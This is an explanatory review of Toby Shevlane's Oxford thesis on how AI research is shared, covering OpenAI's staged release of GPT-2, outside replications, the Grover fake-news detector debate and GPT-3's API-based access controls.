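# Toby Shevlane's Oxford thesis on GPT-2's staged release and the sharing of AI research

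## The thesis, its question and its evidence

Toby Shevlane's *The Artefacts of Intelligence* (2023) is a doctoral thesis about how artificial intelligence (AI) researchers share what they build, and about some early attempts to make them share it more cautiously. Shevlane wrote the thesis, which is about 75,000 words long, at the Centre for Socio-Legal Studies in the University of Oxford's law faculty, supervised by Bettina Lange. Its subtitle is "Governing scientists' contribution to AI proliferation". Proliferation here means the spread of an AI capability to more and more people who can use it without anyone's permission. Shevlane follows three episodes between 2019 and 2021. OpenAI, an AI lab in San Francisco, released a language model called GPT-2 in stages, from the smallest version to the largest. It then kept the successor, GPT-3, on its own computers and let outsiders use it remotely.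 Meanwhile, AI conferences began to review papers on ethical grounds.

Oxford's record of Shevlane's thesis gives 2023 as the copyright year and 15 February 2024 as the date of deposit, but most of the contents are older. Shevlane did his interviews between 2019 and 2021 and finished a draft before 25 April 2022. He then made additions in response to comments from his examiners and supervisor, and was still working on the thesis in late August 2022, since he cites a survey of AI researchers from that month. The thesis is therefore best read as a picture of the field up to about the middle of 2022, especially in remarks such as the one that "at the time of writing" nobody had openly released a model similar to GPT-3.

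Shevlane wrote the thesis while working at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, and joined the AI lab DeepMind as a research scientist in April 2022. GovAI's *Toby Shevlane* page still lists him as an affiliate and features a later paper of his on testing AI models for extreme risks. He has since left DeepMind. Tech.eu's *Mantic which claims to forecast global events emerges from stealth* (2025) names him and Ben Day as founders of Mantic, a London start-up building AI that forecasts world events.

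### GPT-2 and its weights

OpenAI announced GPT-2 to the public on 14 February 2019 in a blog post, *Better language models and their implications* (2019). (Shevlane's footnotes misdate it to 24 February.) GPT-2 is a neural network, a large web of simple computing units. The strength of each connection between units is a number called a weight, or parameter. The largest version of GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as its predecessor, GPT.

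OpenAI set GPT-2's weights by training it on text from 8 million web pages that users of the forum Reddit had linked to and other users had rated well. The model repeatedly predicted the next word of this text from the words before it, and the training program adjusted the weights according to how well it did. To generate text with the trained model, a user types a few opening lines, and software repeatedly draws a word from the model's predictions and adds it to the text. When OpenAI's staff supplied two sentences about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, GPT-2 continued with a Dr. Jorge Pérez of the University of La Paz and the valley where he had found them.

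The quality of GPT-2's writing was uneven. OpenAI found that about half the samples on familiar subjects such as Brexit were reasonable. The model often did badly on technical subjects, and it sometimes described fires burning under water. It could also attempt translation, summarisation and reading comprehension without any training for those tasks, though specialised systems did them much better.

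GPT-2 was a problem for anyone worried about misuse because its trained weights fit in a file. Anyone who has the file can run, copy and alter the model without repeating the training or asking its makers. At first, OpenAI published only the weights of a much smaller version.

### Who may know what

Shevlane calls such arrangements "knowledge-control regimes", a term he borrows from Stephen Hilgartner, a scholar of science and technology whose 2017 book *Reordering Life* is about the Human Genome Project. A knowledge-control regime is any arrangement, formal or informal, that determines who may see, use or share a piece of knowledge and who owes what to whom. Military classification and patents are both examples.

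Confidentiality between a therapist and a patient illustrates the parts of a regime. The patient has a right to the therapist's silence, and the therapist has a duty to keep it. The patient is free to tell anyone, and the therapist has no right to prevent this. The patient can also change the terms, for instance by allowing the therapist to write to a doctor. Hilgartner took this way of breaking a relationship into rights, duties and freedoms from the legal philosopher Wesley Hohfeld. It lets Shevlane describe a statute, a software licence and a mere habit among scientists in the same terms. Many regimes exist to spread knowledge rather than keep it secret, including the two that already governed AI research in 2019.

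The more important of them was conference publication. AI researchers write short papers, typically about eight pages, and submit them to a few prestigious conferences, of which NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR cover the whole field. Other researchers review the papers for scientific merit, and the conference publishes those it accepts. From then on nobody owns the ideas. An author can demand a citation from people who build on the work but cannot control whether or how they use it. Authors who want that control have to use other means, such as patent law, and few do apart from some industry labs.

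Changing this publishing system would also affect AI researchers' careers. Employers ask applicants for papers at the well-known conferences, and both companies and universities look at publications when they decide on promotions. Submission deadlines shape the working year, and researchers see their friends at the conferences. Shevlane also cites the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who compared science to many people assembling one jigsaw puzzle: each paper adds a small piece, and strangers on different continents can collaborate without arranging to.

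The other regime was an informal expectation that researchers put their code and models online. Researchers upload their code to a site such as GitHub, and reviewers favour papers that link to it. Other people can often use the code to train a model very similar to the one in the paper. But training a large model may take many weeks and cost thousands of dollars or more, so colleagues generally expect the researchers to upload the weights too. Open release means putting a model's weights online for anyone to download; Shevlane calls it open sourcing. The expectation also covers datasets, but less strictly. Google, for example, has not released JFT-300M, a collection of labelled images.

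Researchers shared code and weights for scientific reasons. They treat code much as a biologist treats a lab notebook, and the weights are the most exact description of a model that its makers can give, so sharing both lets others check the result. But unlike a measurement published by an astronomer, the weights are also a working tool, and uploading those of a text generator lets everyone use it.

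Neither regime took risk to society into account, and the details support Shevlane's claim. Reviewers judged whether a method worked as well as its authors said and whether they had cited the right literature. The process of uploading a model included no step for considering misuse, and uploaders had no way of finding out afterwards who was using it. Shevlane also argues that openness helps researchers avoid responsibility. If they had sold access to particular companies or governments, they would soon have faced moral and political questions about the buyers. Because they gave the model to everyone, they could remain ignorant of where it went. His argument concerns what openness permits, and does not require that anyone chose it to avoid responsibility.

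Shevlane knows of no attempt before 2019 to rebuild these arrangements around risk. Other sciences had faced the problem earlier, usually with government involvement. American nuclear research went from open academic work to strict secrecy under the Manhattan Project. In 1988, after a graduate student's program called the Morris worm disrupted the early internet, the US Department of Defense reportedly encouraged researchers at Berkeley not to publish the code they had recovered. In 2011, a federal advisory board recommended against publishing two papers on how to make the H5N1 influenza virus spread more easily between mammals. In AI, labs and conference organisers had to make the decisions, and their field agreed on less. The virologists disagreed about whether publication would do more harm than good, but they knew which papers were in dispute. AI researchers had not settled whether the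 danger lay in models, code or papers, or even what kind of technology they were dealing with.

### The question, and the questions left out

Shevlane asks how the regimes that govern AI research come to take risk into account. For each new arrangement, he examines what gives anyone the power to enforce it, how knowledge about risk reaches the people who decide, how it treats scientists compared with everyone else, and which research outputs people single out as dangerous. He also returns several times to a secondary question, whether anyone can govern the field in its present form. He had expected to write about secrecy, and had read up on the codebreakers at Bletchley Park, but he mostly found people trying to produce more knowledge. They wanted to know whether a model could be misused, whether anyone was misusing it, and how to tell policymakers.

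Shevlane sets aside the questions of why anybody should govern the outputs of AI research and who should do it. He treats concern about risk as the motive of the people he studies and does not try to show that it was justified. These limits are reasonable for a study of institutions, but they make the thesis much weaker evidence on whether GPT-2 was dangerous enough to withhold than on whether OpenAI's way of withholding it could work, on which it is good evidence. He partly departs from these limits in the conclusion, where he sketches a future in which companies do most AI development and governments regulate them, while saying that he has no confident answer to how the most advanced AI should be developed.

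### Interviews, tweets and documents

The main evidence is 42 interviews with 37 people, most of them about an hour long. Shevlane spoke to people who designed the new arrangements and to researchers affected by them. He met some at the four large AI conferences he attended in 2019 and 2020 and found others by sending bulk emails to researchers who had published conference papers. Most interviewees appear under gender-neutral pseudonyms, although many had agreed to be named. The two main interviewees from OpenAI are CAMERON, a senior member of the lab, and ROBIN, a member of its policy team.

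In addition to conducting interviews, he gathered thousands of tweets. In 2019 he mapped who followed whom among English-speaking AI researchers on Twitter to find prominent people he had missed. He also read blog posts, job adverts, technical documentation and discussions on forums such as Reddit. He sorted all this material into themes, which he revised as he went. He did not study policymakers or the software developers who use AI inside ordinary companies.

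Shevlane acknowledges that his sample is not random. The vast majority of the people he emailed never replied, and a few declined because they did not think about his topics and preferred to do their research. Those who agreed were probably more interested than their colleagues in risk or in publishing. So the interviews cannot show what share of AI researchers held a given view, and they may well make the field look more thoughtful about risk than it was. This matters less for reconstructing how a handful of people designed a new regime, because that depends on reaching those people, and in OpenAI's case he reached several.

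Many interviewees were also guarded. Shevlane felt that a number of them saw him as an outsider, almost a journalist, and responded by defending the existing way of publishing. He did not take everything they said at face value, and he treats the defensiveness itself as evidence. That seems fair for a study of resistance to change, though it leaves open how much of the resistance was conviction and how much was a reaction to being interviewed by an outsider.

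The thesis has the least evidence about what went on inside OpenAI. Shevlane did not have free access to the lab's workings and says that he is not analysing it as an organisation. His account of the GPT-2 decision therefore relies on what a few insiders chose to tell him, some of it well after the event. CAMERON, for example, refers to 2020 as the current year, so was speaking at least ten months after the announcement, when everyone knew how the release had turned out. The blog post of February 2019 is a useful check because it was written before the outcome was known. It confirms that OpenAI regarded the release as an experiment and expected that others could reproduce the model, but it cannot confirm what people said to one another in the preceding months.

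Shevlane declares his own interests at the end of the thesis. He joined DeepMind after finishing the draft. DeepMind and its parent company, Alphabet, sell the kinds of AI he writes about, and four of his interviewees worked for one or the other. The timing reduces the conflict of interest, but he had presumably accepted the job some time earlier, and a reader cannot tell which passages he added after joining. His funding came from Britain's Economic and Social Research Council, with some late support from the Long-term Future Fund, a grant-maker concerned with catastrophic risks. He also had fairly close ties to the people he was studying. OpenAI thanked Allan Dafoe, among others, for comments on drafts of the GPT-2 announcement, and Shevlane wrote an unpublished manuscript with Dafoe in 2021. These ties probably helped him gain access, and they may have made him readier to see the release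 as its designers saw it.

None of this weakens the chapter on GPT-2 much, because the main events took place in public and his account can be compared with other people's records. It matters more for the closing proposal, in which AI companies would keep their methods as trade secrets under government rules. His new employer stood to gain from that arrangement, and his interviews left out policymakers, so they provide little evidence about whether governments would do their part.

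## Staged release: what OpenAI's staff expected and what happened

In February 2019 OpenAI released the smallest version of GPT-2, kept back three larger ones and promised to discuss the strategy again in six months. It first called this a staged release in May, when it released the next size up and updated its blog post. Staged release means openly releasing a family of models from smallest to largest over time, while watching how people use the earlier ones. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), a survey of release methods, still uses GPT-2 as its example and describes the pauses between stages as time to monitor misuse and study possible harms.

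Shevlane reads this as an attempt to escape the Collingridge dilemma, which is that by the time anyone knows what a technology does to society, it has usually spread too far to change. OpenAI wanted to learn about the model's effects faster and let it spread more slowly. That could work only if GPT-2 did something both new and risky, if other groups able to build such a model also held back, and if the small versions taught OpenAI something about the large ones.

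### What the staff feared and foresaw

Before OpenAI had a model it might withhold, some of its staff co-wrote a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI, which raised but did not answer the question of whether researchers should delay or withhold some findings. Soon afterwards OpenAI adopted a charter in which it predicted that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing. One of the report's co-authors at OpenAI told Shevlane that it is easy to talk about publication norms and harder to act on them.

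According to CAMERON, people at the lab played with GPT-2 during 2018 and wondered whether they had built "deep fakes for text". Some people urged CAMERON not to release it before the American midterm elections that November. Another interviewee from OpenAI mentioned the misinformation on Facebook around the 2016 and 2018 elections. The model kept improving with further training. Around the turn of the year, CAMERON used it in an airport to generate fake news about Theresa May and Brexit, and about Miley Cyrus shoplifting. CAMERON posted samples to colleagues without picking out the best ones, and the colleagues grew more alarmed.

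Concern about misuse was only part of the motive. CAMERON said that OpenAI wanted to "take a stance and do something different to the default", and ROBIN agreed that the decision was partly symbolic. The staff also wanted to act before Google did. In January 2019, Google researchers had published a blog post about Transformer-XL, a related model design, and listed writing realistic, long articles among its exciting applications. CAMERON and others expected Google to play down the risks and wanted to frame the discussion first. Another reason to act early was that withholding GPT-2 would achieve little once another lab had released an equivalent.

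CAMERON thought labs had to start changing their norms while this still seemed "a big joke", or they would not be ready in five years, when it would be very important. In the same interview, in 2020, CAMERON predicted that within two years the habit of openly releasing everything would look very odd. This was half right. OpenAI itself had stopped releasing the weights of its strongest language models by then, but open release evidently did not look odd to the company Stability AI. In 2022 it offered its image generator Stable Diffusion for remote use as a first step towards releasing the weights, which leaked 12 days later.

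OpenAI promised much less in public. It expected that others could reproduce GPT-2, so it hoped only to limit how many organisations would release a copy at first and to give the field time to talk. Those aims are a fairer test of the release than whether it kept the model out of circulation.

### The identification problem

To stage a release, a lab has to identify a risky ability of its model that is not yet widely available. Shevlane calls this the identification problem. GPT-2 was an unusually good candidate for staged release because earlier models could not write such coherent text, but OpenAI still had trouble making the case.

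Progress in AI usually comes in small steps, partly because of how conferences give credit. JAMIE, a researcher at DeepMind, complained that the first and last names on a paper get most of the credit, whereas nobody ranks the engineers who build Gmail. Large teams seldom form as a result, so advances build up across many papers. GPT-2 was a larger version of known designs. One researcher joked on Twitter that it was now dangerous because it had beaten the previous best model by 0.8 on a measure of how well a model predicts Wikipedia text. Another wrote in a blog post that the work was squarely in the mainstream of the field.

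The joke is less convincing than it seems, because a small improvement in predicting words can come with a large improvement in the coherence of a whole page, which matters to someone producing fake news. But the critics were partly right, because OpenAI had no agreed test for when a model had made that larger improvement.

OpenAI also needed to show something new, which limited the risks it could raise. Language models can classify and search text, which is useful for surveillance, but Google's BERT, released in 2018, already did these tasks about as well as GPT-2. Withholding GPT-2 over surveillance would have had little visible effect, so OpenAI concentrated on text generation, where GPT-2 was clearly ahead.

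Researchers also tended to take a warning about a powerful new ability as a claim to have invented one. University researchers already resented industry labs for marketing their papers better and collecting more citations. OpenAI had briefed a few journalists before the announcement, and some researchers complained that reporters had known about the work before other scientists. In 2019 OpenAI was also raising capital and moving away from being a non-profit, so onlookers suspected that it was exaggerating to attract investors. None of this shows that the warning was wrong, but it led many of the people whose cooperation OpenAI needed to see the warning as advertising.

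### Who released a copy

Accounts of GPT-2 differ on the sizes of its versions. OpenAI first gave the three smaller ones as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters, then corrected the figures to 124, 355 and 774 million. The models had not changed. OpenAI's more exact figure for the largest is 1,558 million. The table uses the corrected sizes, as does OpenAI's final report on the release, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019).

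| Date in 2019 | Developer | Parameters | What the developer made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | OpenAI | 124 million | Weights |
| May | OpenAI | 355 million | Weights |
| June | Connor Leahy | 1.5 billion | Code, but no weights |
| August | NVIDIA | 8.3 billion | Code, but no weights |
| 20 August | OpenAI | 774 million | Weights |
| 22 August | Two students at Brown | 1.5 billion | Weights |
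| September | Salesforce | 1.63 billion | Weights |
| 5 November | OpenAI | 1.5 billion | Weights |

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced on 6 June that he had replicated the largest GPT-2 and would release his model on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, Leahy (2019) estimated that the work had taken about 200 hours. He had never used this type of model before. He told Shevlane that he distrusted authority and that OpenAI had made GPT-2 more enticing by withholding it.

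The next day Leahy was on a call with Jack Clark, the head of OpenAI's policy team, and two of GPT-2's authors. Clark described possible misuses in more detail than the blog post had, citing Russian disinformation during the annexation of Crimea. Leahy still leaned towards release. Then he spoke to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to build superintelligent AI safely. Shlegeris thought that Leahy's model would do little harm, but he argued that labs would later build far more powerful systems and that the field needed a habit of caution before then. Leahy agreed at once, and on 13 June he announced that he would not release the model.

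Leahy was giving up less than it had seemed. With help from OpenAI, he had found that his copy was much weaker than the original. On one standard test, where lower is better, GPT-2 scored 18.67 and his model 43.79. In *Addendum*, Leahy (2019) doubted that his model was even as dangerous as the small version OpenAI had released in February, but he thought its faults were easy to fix and that others could use it as a shortcut to a better one. The episode is good evidence that argument could sway a determined outsider, but weak evidence that an undergraduate could already have undone OpenAI's plan.

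On 20 August OpenAI reported that nobody had yet publicly released a full-size model. Two days later Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, master's students at Brown University, put one online. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues stressed that the students had no experience of language modelling and concluded that a great many other people could do the same. They had adapted the code of Grover, a fake-news generator that another group had published in May, and had rebuilt OpenAI's training text from links on Reddit. Their model generally scored slightly worse than the largest GPT-2 and better than the second largest. They had emailed some of GPT-2's researchers for technical advice but received no reply, and they never spoke to the policy team. The text they collected outlasted the model, and Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023)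 describes new interest in it after chatbots became popular.

In September researchers at the software company Salesforce released CTRL. *CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019) called it the largest language model yet made public. Critics of OpenAI had argued that GPT-2 was too hard to control to be much use to propagandists. CTRL was built to fix that weakness by letting users steer it with a code at the start of the text, for example one for product reviews or for Reddit's forum on conspiracy theories.

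Keskar and colleagues defended the release as good for science and argued that voluntary moratoriums had been inadequate in the past. They also said they had sought review from experts at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and other organisations, and that the experts had drawn on "a broad set of values from across society". But a staff member at the Partnership told Shevlane that only its own staff, and none of its partner organisations, had taken part. The staff supplied a draft list of questions, such as why the researchers might regret publication a year later. Salesforce's researchers answered them in private with an in-house ethics team and sent back a summary of their conclusions. When Shevlane asked to see the answers, Salesforce told him they were confidential. The Partnership's staff did not recommend release and did not think it was their place to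 do so.

Salesforce's researchers tried to anticipate malicious uses, and they posted a code of conduct and an email address where users could report what they were doing. But they acknowledged that the code had no legal force, and they could not take back the weights after releasing them.

OpenAI released the largest GPT-2 on 5 November, when comparable models had been online for more than two months. OpenAI said it had kept to its plan so that the field would have a test case of a complete staged release. CAMERON admitted to Shevlane that the spread of similar models had also contributed to the decision.

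### Who held back

By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and none had yet released a full-sized copy. This is probably the best evidence that coordination worked for a time, though the groups' motives varied.

Hugging Face, which otherwise favoured open release, wrote in May that it would not release a larger model until OpenAI did. One of its staff told Shevlane that releasing one first would have been unfair to OpenAI, from which the company had borrowed so much, and that they expected OpenAI to release the model soon anyway. AI21, an Israeli company, released only a 345-million-parameter version of its own text generator. It thought OpenAI overrated the danger of fake news, but followed OpenAI's lead out of respect for colleagues who had thought hard about the matter. Both companies explained their decisions publicly at the time.

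The evidence on the larger companies is weaker. NVIDIA trained a model five times the size of GPT-2 and published the code without the weights. CAMERON told Shevlane that NVIDIA wanted to avoid bad publicity. CAMERON also said that Microsoft withheld the weights of its 17-billion-parameter Turing-NLG because of the risks of text generation. Shevlane could not get interviews with the people who built these models. Google publicly cited safety and bias as its reasons for withholding a 2.6-billion-parameter chatbot. But Google's chatbot and Turing-NLG date from early 2020, after OpenAI had finished releasing GPT-2, so withholding them cannot have helped the staged release, though it may show that norms had shifted.

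Shevlane argues that companies find this kind of restraint easier than universities do. Companies review papers before publication, can overrule their researchers, and employ lawyers, press officers and policy staff who worry about risk. A university has little power to stop a student from uploading a model. Over half the papers at ICML in 2020 listed only academic affiliations, and nearly 500 organisations contributed papers.

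### What a copy cost

The size of the group that had to cooperate depended on the price of computing, which Shevlane puts at $25,000 to $50,000 for a model like GPT-2. Other figures range from under $10,000 to $500,000, largely because they count different things. Leahy valued the computing he used at about $43,000 but spent only €600 to €800 of his own money. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted by Willison (2026), also arrives at about $43,000 for OpenAI's original training run, based on 32 of Google's TPU chips running for 168 hours at $8 an hour each.

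The students at Brown used computing worth $500,000. Gokaslan told Shevlane that most of it was wasted, since they trained ten models and the first was the best. That works out to $50,000 a model, roughly the figure their post now gives. They removed the larger figure after a reader asked who had $500,000 to spare. Gokaslan thought that a patient person could make do with a single run on slower hardware, which would take more than a month and cost under $10,000.

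Google supplied most of the computing power for this, through a programme at its cloud business that gave Leahy and the Brown students free use of TPUs. Leahy had almost given up for lack of computing power when the programme's staff asked him for feedback, heard what he was building and offered him a much larger machine. Gokaslan thought Google had a commercial motive. He explained that for a while GPT-2 was much easier to train on TPUs than on NVIDIA's chips, so every copy advertised Google's hardware. He also recalled that the programme's staff had asked the students to release their model quietly. This is one student's view of Google's motives, but it is consistent with the fact that the teams behind Grover and CTRL also thanked Google for help with computing.

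It is misleading to sort the companies into those that cooperated and those that did not, because Google and NVIDIA each did both. Google's cloud business paid for copies of GPT-2, and Google later withheld a chatbot of its own. NVIDIA withheld its model's weights but published code that, Gokaslan said, a high-school student with enough money could use to train such a model.

### A delay of four to seven months

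Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success. He estimates that it delayed a malicious actor from downloading a model similar to the largest GPT-2 by about four to seven months. The lower figure presumably reflects Grover, because by early summer its makers were emailing their largest model to researchers after light checks. The delay was just over six months, from 14 February to 22 August, if we count only weights that anyone could download.

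When OpenAI announced GPT-2, an assistant professor at New York University predicted that one person with enough computing power could reproduce the results in a month or two. Critics like him were right that copies would appear, but the copies took longer than they expected. In February, OpenAI had asked for a smaller initial group of developers and some time for discussion, and it got roughly that.

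It is less certain how much of the delay OpenAI caused. Some groups held back because of its warning, but the warning also attracted imitators. Leahy wanted to copy GPT-2 partly because OpenAI had made it mysterious, and the Brown students began their replication because they could not get the model to study. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that OpenAI had not known before the announcement whether or how soon other labs would publish similar systems, and that afterwards it was largely unable to find out how far replication efforts had got.

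### What the small versions revealed

CAMERON recalled that in April 2019 a colleague in OpenAI's policy team pointed out that they had nowhere near enough research to make good decisions. Over the following months, staff watched websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation, and consulted security experts.

Solaiman and colleagues found some discussion of misuse on public forums, which had declined by mid-May, and a small number of explicit plans. The people involved showed little technical skill. In November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". This is reassuring about spammers and internet trolls, but it is little evidence about governments and other well-funded groups, whose activity OpenAI admitted it could hardly observe. Several governments had experimented with GPT-2 or similar models. The monitoring was therefore weakest for the groups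 that mattered most, since the fear of organised election disinformation was largely about them.

OpenAI learned more from the outside researchers it allowed to test the larger versions before release. At Cornell University, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain asked people to rate the credibility of news stories written by GPT-2. Stories from the 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07 out of 10, those from the 774-million version 6.72, and those from the largest version 6.91. Because the largest version scored only slightly higher than the 774-million one, OpenAI became more willing to release it. Kreps and McCain needed access to the largest model for this comparison, but they could have made it without any public release of the smaller ones.

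The small versions of GPT-2 were a poor guide to how well text from the larger ones could be detected. OpenAI's simplest detector identified 88 per cent of samples correctly when the smallest model wrote the fakes, but only 74 per cent when the largest did. A better detector reached about 95 per cent on the largest model, which OpenAI still considered too low to rely on alone. Solaiman and colleagues also found that training a detector on a small model's text made it worse at catching a larger model's.

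OpenAI learned more from a later staged release, in 2021, of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. ROBIN told Shevlane that OpenAI had flagged surveillance as a concern. Steering programs that generate images became a popular use of CLIP, but ROBIN said OpenAI had thought less about it before the release than afterwards.

In August, OpenAI still planned to release the largest version of GPT-2 within a few months unless its partners' research or evidence of misuse gave it a reason to wait. But after the Brown students and Salesforce had released their models, OpenAI had little left to withhold, so even an alarming discovery could have changed little. Clark, who had since moved to the AI company Anthropic, looked back on the decision in a 2024 essay quoted in *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024). He warned that people can be right about a future danger and still badly wrong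 about when it will arrive, which becomes a serious problem when they use their prediction to justify policy in the present.

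## Giving researchers access without giving the model away

While OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2, it let some outside researchers study them, though most others had to wait for the public release. In August 2019 it named four partners. Cornell University was testing whether people believe machine-written disinformation, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies was looking at how terrorists and extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon was studying its biases. The University of Texas at Austin was checking whether detectors could still recognise its text after someone had trained it further on a particular subject. Partners who received the model signed a licence that barred them from passing it on or using it for anything other than their research.

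Shevlane found that many of them resented this. They were used to sharing models with one another, and the public got access as a side effect. They also thought that judging GPT-2's safety was a research question and therefore their job. BELLAMY, a postdoctoral researcher at an American university, argued that people understand a model better once many of them have tried different things with it. ALEXIS, a doctoral student at Berkeley, agreed but pointed out that if open study shows a model is dangerous, everyone already has it by then.

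### Grover and the case for release

Some researchers went further and argued that withholding a text generator was more dangerous than releasing it. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, made the fullest version of this argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. People who want to spread fake news will soon have good text generators, whatever the labs do.
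2. To defend against machine-written text, researchers must study how generators write.
3. They can do this properly only if they have a strong generator to work with.
4. A lab that withholds its generator therefore hampers defenders more than attackers.

Zellers and colleagues at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI tested the idea by building both a fake-news generator and a defence against it. The generator, Grover, shared GPT-2's design and came in similar sizes, but was trained on news. A user supplied a headline, a date and the web address of a news site, and Grover generated a matching article. When paid raters scored articles from propaganda sites for trustworthiness, the originals averaged 2.19 out of 3 and Grover's rewrites 2.42. The largest version cost about $25,000 to train, plus $10,000 to collect the data, which supports the first premise.

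The team then turned Grover into a detector by training it on 5,000 of its own articles and 5,000 by people. It classified 92 per cent of new articles correctly, compared with 73 per cent for the best existing detectors. Zellers and colleagues think it did so well because it could recognise how the generator chose its words. Grover chose each word only from the most likely candidates, and a detector built from the same model can identify where that cut-off lies. People sometimes use words beyond it. If the permitted candidates make up 96 per cent of the probability at each step, a human writer would keep to them for 100 words in a row less than 2 per cent of the time.

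Grover's detector reached 92 per cent accuracy under favourable conditions. It had 1.5 billion parameters, while the other detectors had at most 355 million. At that smaller size, Grover scored 79.5 per cent against the largest generator, and a detector based on GPT-2 scored 70.1. The larger detector had also trained on thousands of articles from the generator it was tested against. When it had only 16 to 256 of these articles, and the rest of its training examples came from a weaker version of Grover, its accuracy fell to about 78 per cent. However, a detector trained on Grover's articles caught 96 per cent of the news written by the largest GPT-2.

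OpenAI thought that a detector in everyday use would need to be right at least 99.9 per cent of the time. A detector that was 92 per cent accurate on both genuine and fake articles would wrongly flag 80,000 of every million genuine ones. Success with news also did not carry over to every other kind of text. *Detecting Cross-Modal Inconsistency to Defend Against Neural Fake News* (2020) cites a finding that neither Grover nor GPT-2 could accurately detect fake product reviews.

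Grover is therefore decent evidence for the second premise and weaker evidence for the third. Its makers needed a strong generator, but not OpenAI's, because they built their own. Their argument also supports giving generators to researchers, but not necessarily to everyone. They acted accordingly at first, putting the detectors and smaller generators online and emailing the largest generator to researchers who asked. Rowan Zellers told Shevlane that he checked applicants by Googling their names. He was not personally worried about the model, but thought a full release might "rub people the wrong way". The team released the largest Grover publicly in September 2019, reasoning that other large models were already available.

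### Machine guns and bulletproof vests

SAMWELL, a researcher at a large academic lab, called the argument motivated reasoning. He said that giving everyone early nuclear technology would not have produced great defences against nuclear weapons, and that attackers could probably work around text detectors easily. Shevlane made a similar point to Zellers, saying that releasing 1,000 machine guns with 1,000 bulletproof vests would make the world more dangerous, and asked why releasing a generator with its detector would make it safer. Zellers agreed about the guns, but said that in a world full of them, researchers should be able to study them and design better protection. Shevlane objects that this assumes a gun's inner workings show how to defend against it, which need not be true.

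Text generators suit Zellers's argument better than guns or bombs do, because the traces his detector picks up come from how the generator works. SAMWELL's other point is harder to answer, because an attacker can change how the software picks words or train the model further, and OpenAI had found that further training made detection less accurate. A detector also protects nobody unless websites pay to run it and readers care about the result, which is why Zellers accepted that detectors were not a complete answer.

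ROBIN, from OpenAI's policy team, doubted that AI researchers were the right people to judge the main risks. ROBIN said they could help with detection but had no idea how someone might use a model "in East Africa to topple governments", so OpenAI was consulting experts on disinformation. This is a good reason not to leave the assessment to AI researchers, but it does little to justify restricting access, because social scientists need the model too. The Cornell team could not have measured how far people believed GPT-2's stories without it.

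Although Shevlane is sceptical of the case for openness, he concedes that giving researchers so little access weakened the staged release. The restrictions gave some of them a reason to copy the model. Zellers's group wanted to study ways of picking words that make generated text harder to detect. OpenAI offered them a demonstration of one of the smaller versions, but they could not have the weights or change how the software picked words. So they built their own model, Grover, much as the students at Brown made their own GPT-2.

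### A file or a service

Shevlane attributes the difficulty to a model being both information and a tool. It is a file of weights that people can copy and pass on, but it also performs tasks, such as writing an essay or sorting posts by their politics, and people can use it for these without having the file. OpenAI treated GPT-2 as information, so it could choose only which files to release and when, and it could not recall a file afterwards. When Amazon found that it had no right to sell certain copies of *1984* and *Animal Farm*, it could delete them from customers' Kindles, but only because it controlled the software on those devices. A lab does not control the computers that have downloaded its model.

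Withholding part of the information does not solve the problem, because no part of a language model contains only the harmful uses. By contrast, police can use a sniffer dog to find out whether a bag contains drugs without learning what else is in it. Microsoft released DialoGPT, a chatbot prone to offensive remarks, without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users either could not generate text or found substitute code online and had the full model. The smaller versions of GPT-2 had a similar fault, since they were worse at harmless tasks as well as harmful ones.

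OpenAI let outsiders use GPT-3 without giving them the model file. In June 2020, it gave a first group of users access to its application programming interface (API), through which outside software sends requests to a model and receives its outputs. CAMERON recalled that the service had started around January 2020 as a tool for the lab's own staff, who then realised it might sell. So OpenAI did not design it purely for safety, though ROBIN saw it as "unfinished business from GPT-2".

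The API let OpenAI control how people used GPT-3. Developers who wanted to build the model into a product had to submit it for approval first, and OpenAI's rules prohibited products that posted on social media, gave users unrestricted use of the model or had political purposes. Staff sometimes tested a product for ways to misuse it. By March 2021 GPT-3 was producing 4.5 billion words a day, too many for people to read, so OpenAI built software to scan for political material and other misuse. OpenAI also limited how much each customer could use the model, partly to stop anyone from training a copy on its outputs, and could shut off customers who broke the rules. These controls depended on there being few groups that could afford to train a rival to GPT-3, since a free copy would have let people avoid them.

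### Judging uses and correcting course

Shevlane finds two advantages in this arrangement. The first, which he calls risk disaggregation, is that a lab can judge each use separately. With GPT-2, OpenAI had to weigh the good and bad uses of the whole model together. With GPT-3, it could permit a program that extracts keywords and refuse one that writes spam. It could also consider risks it had largely ignored with GPT-2, such as medical diagnosis and the extraction of personal information. Shevlane suggests that having finer control over risks leads people to discuss them in more detail, though he grants that GPT-3 was also more capable and OpenAI had had longer to think.

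But detailed rules are hard to write. CAMERON wanted users to be able to show GPT-3 to their friends, but not to put it on a stage in London and ask it about Mohammed. CAMERON found this difference very difficult to express in legal terms.

The second advantage, iteration, is that a lab can correct its mistakes. This bears directly on the Collingridge dilemma, David Collingridge's point in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people learn a technology's effects too late to reverse them easily. Staged release helped people learn a little about the effects, but each release was permanent, and nobody could learn from the small models what only the large ones could do. Through the API, OpenAI could see what customers were doing with its best model and change the rules afterwards.

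This worked fairly well with AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that used GPT-3 to continue the player's story. In April 2021 it emerged that some players were using it to generate sexual stories about children. OpenAI had detected this through its monitoring and asked the game's makers to add a filter. ROBIN said the problem had somewhat surprised the lab, which had been better prepared for political misuse. The filter was crude, and players complained about their privacy and false alarms over phrases such as "8-year-old laptop". But OpenAI had dealt with an unforeseen use without withdrawing GPT-3 from everyone else.

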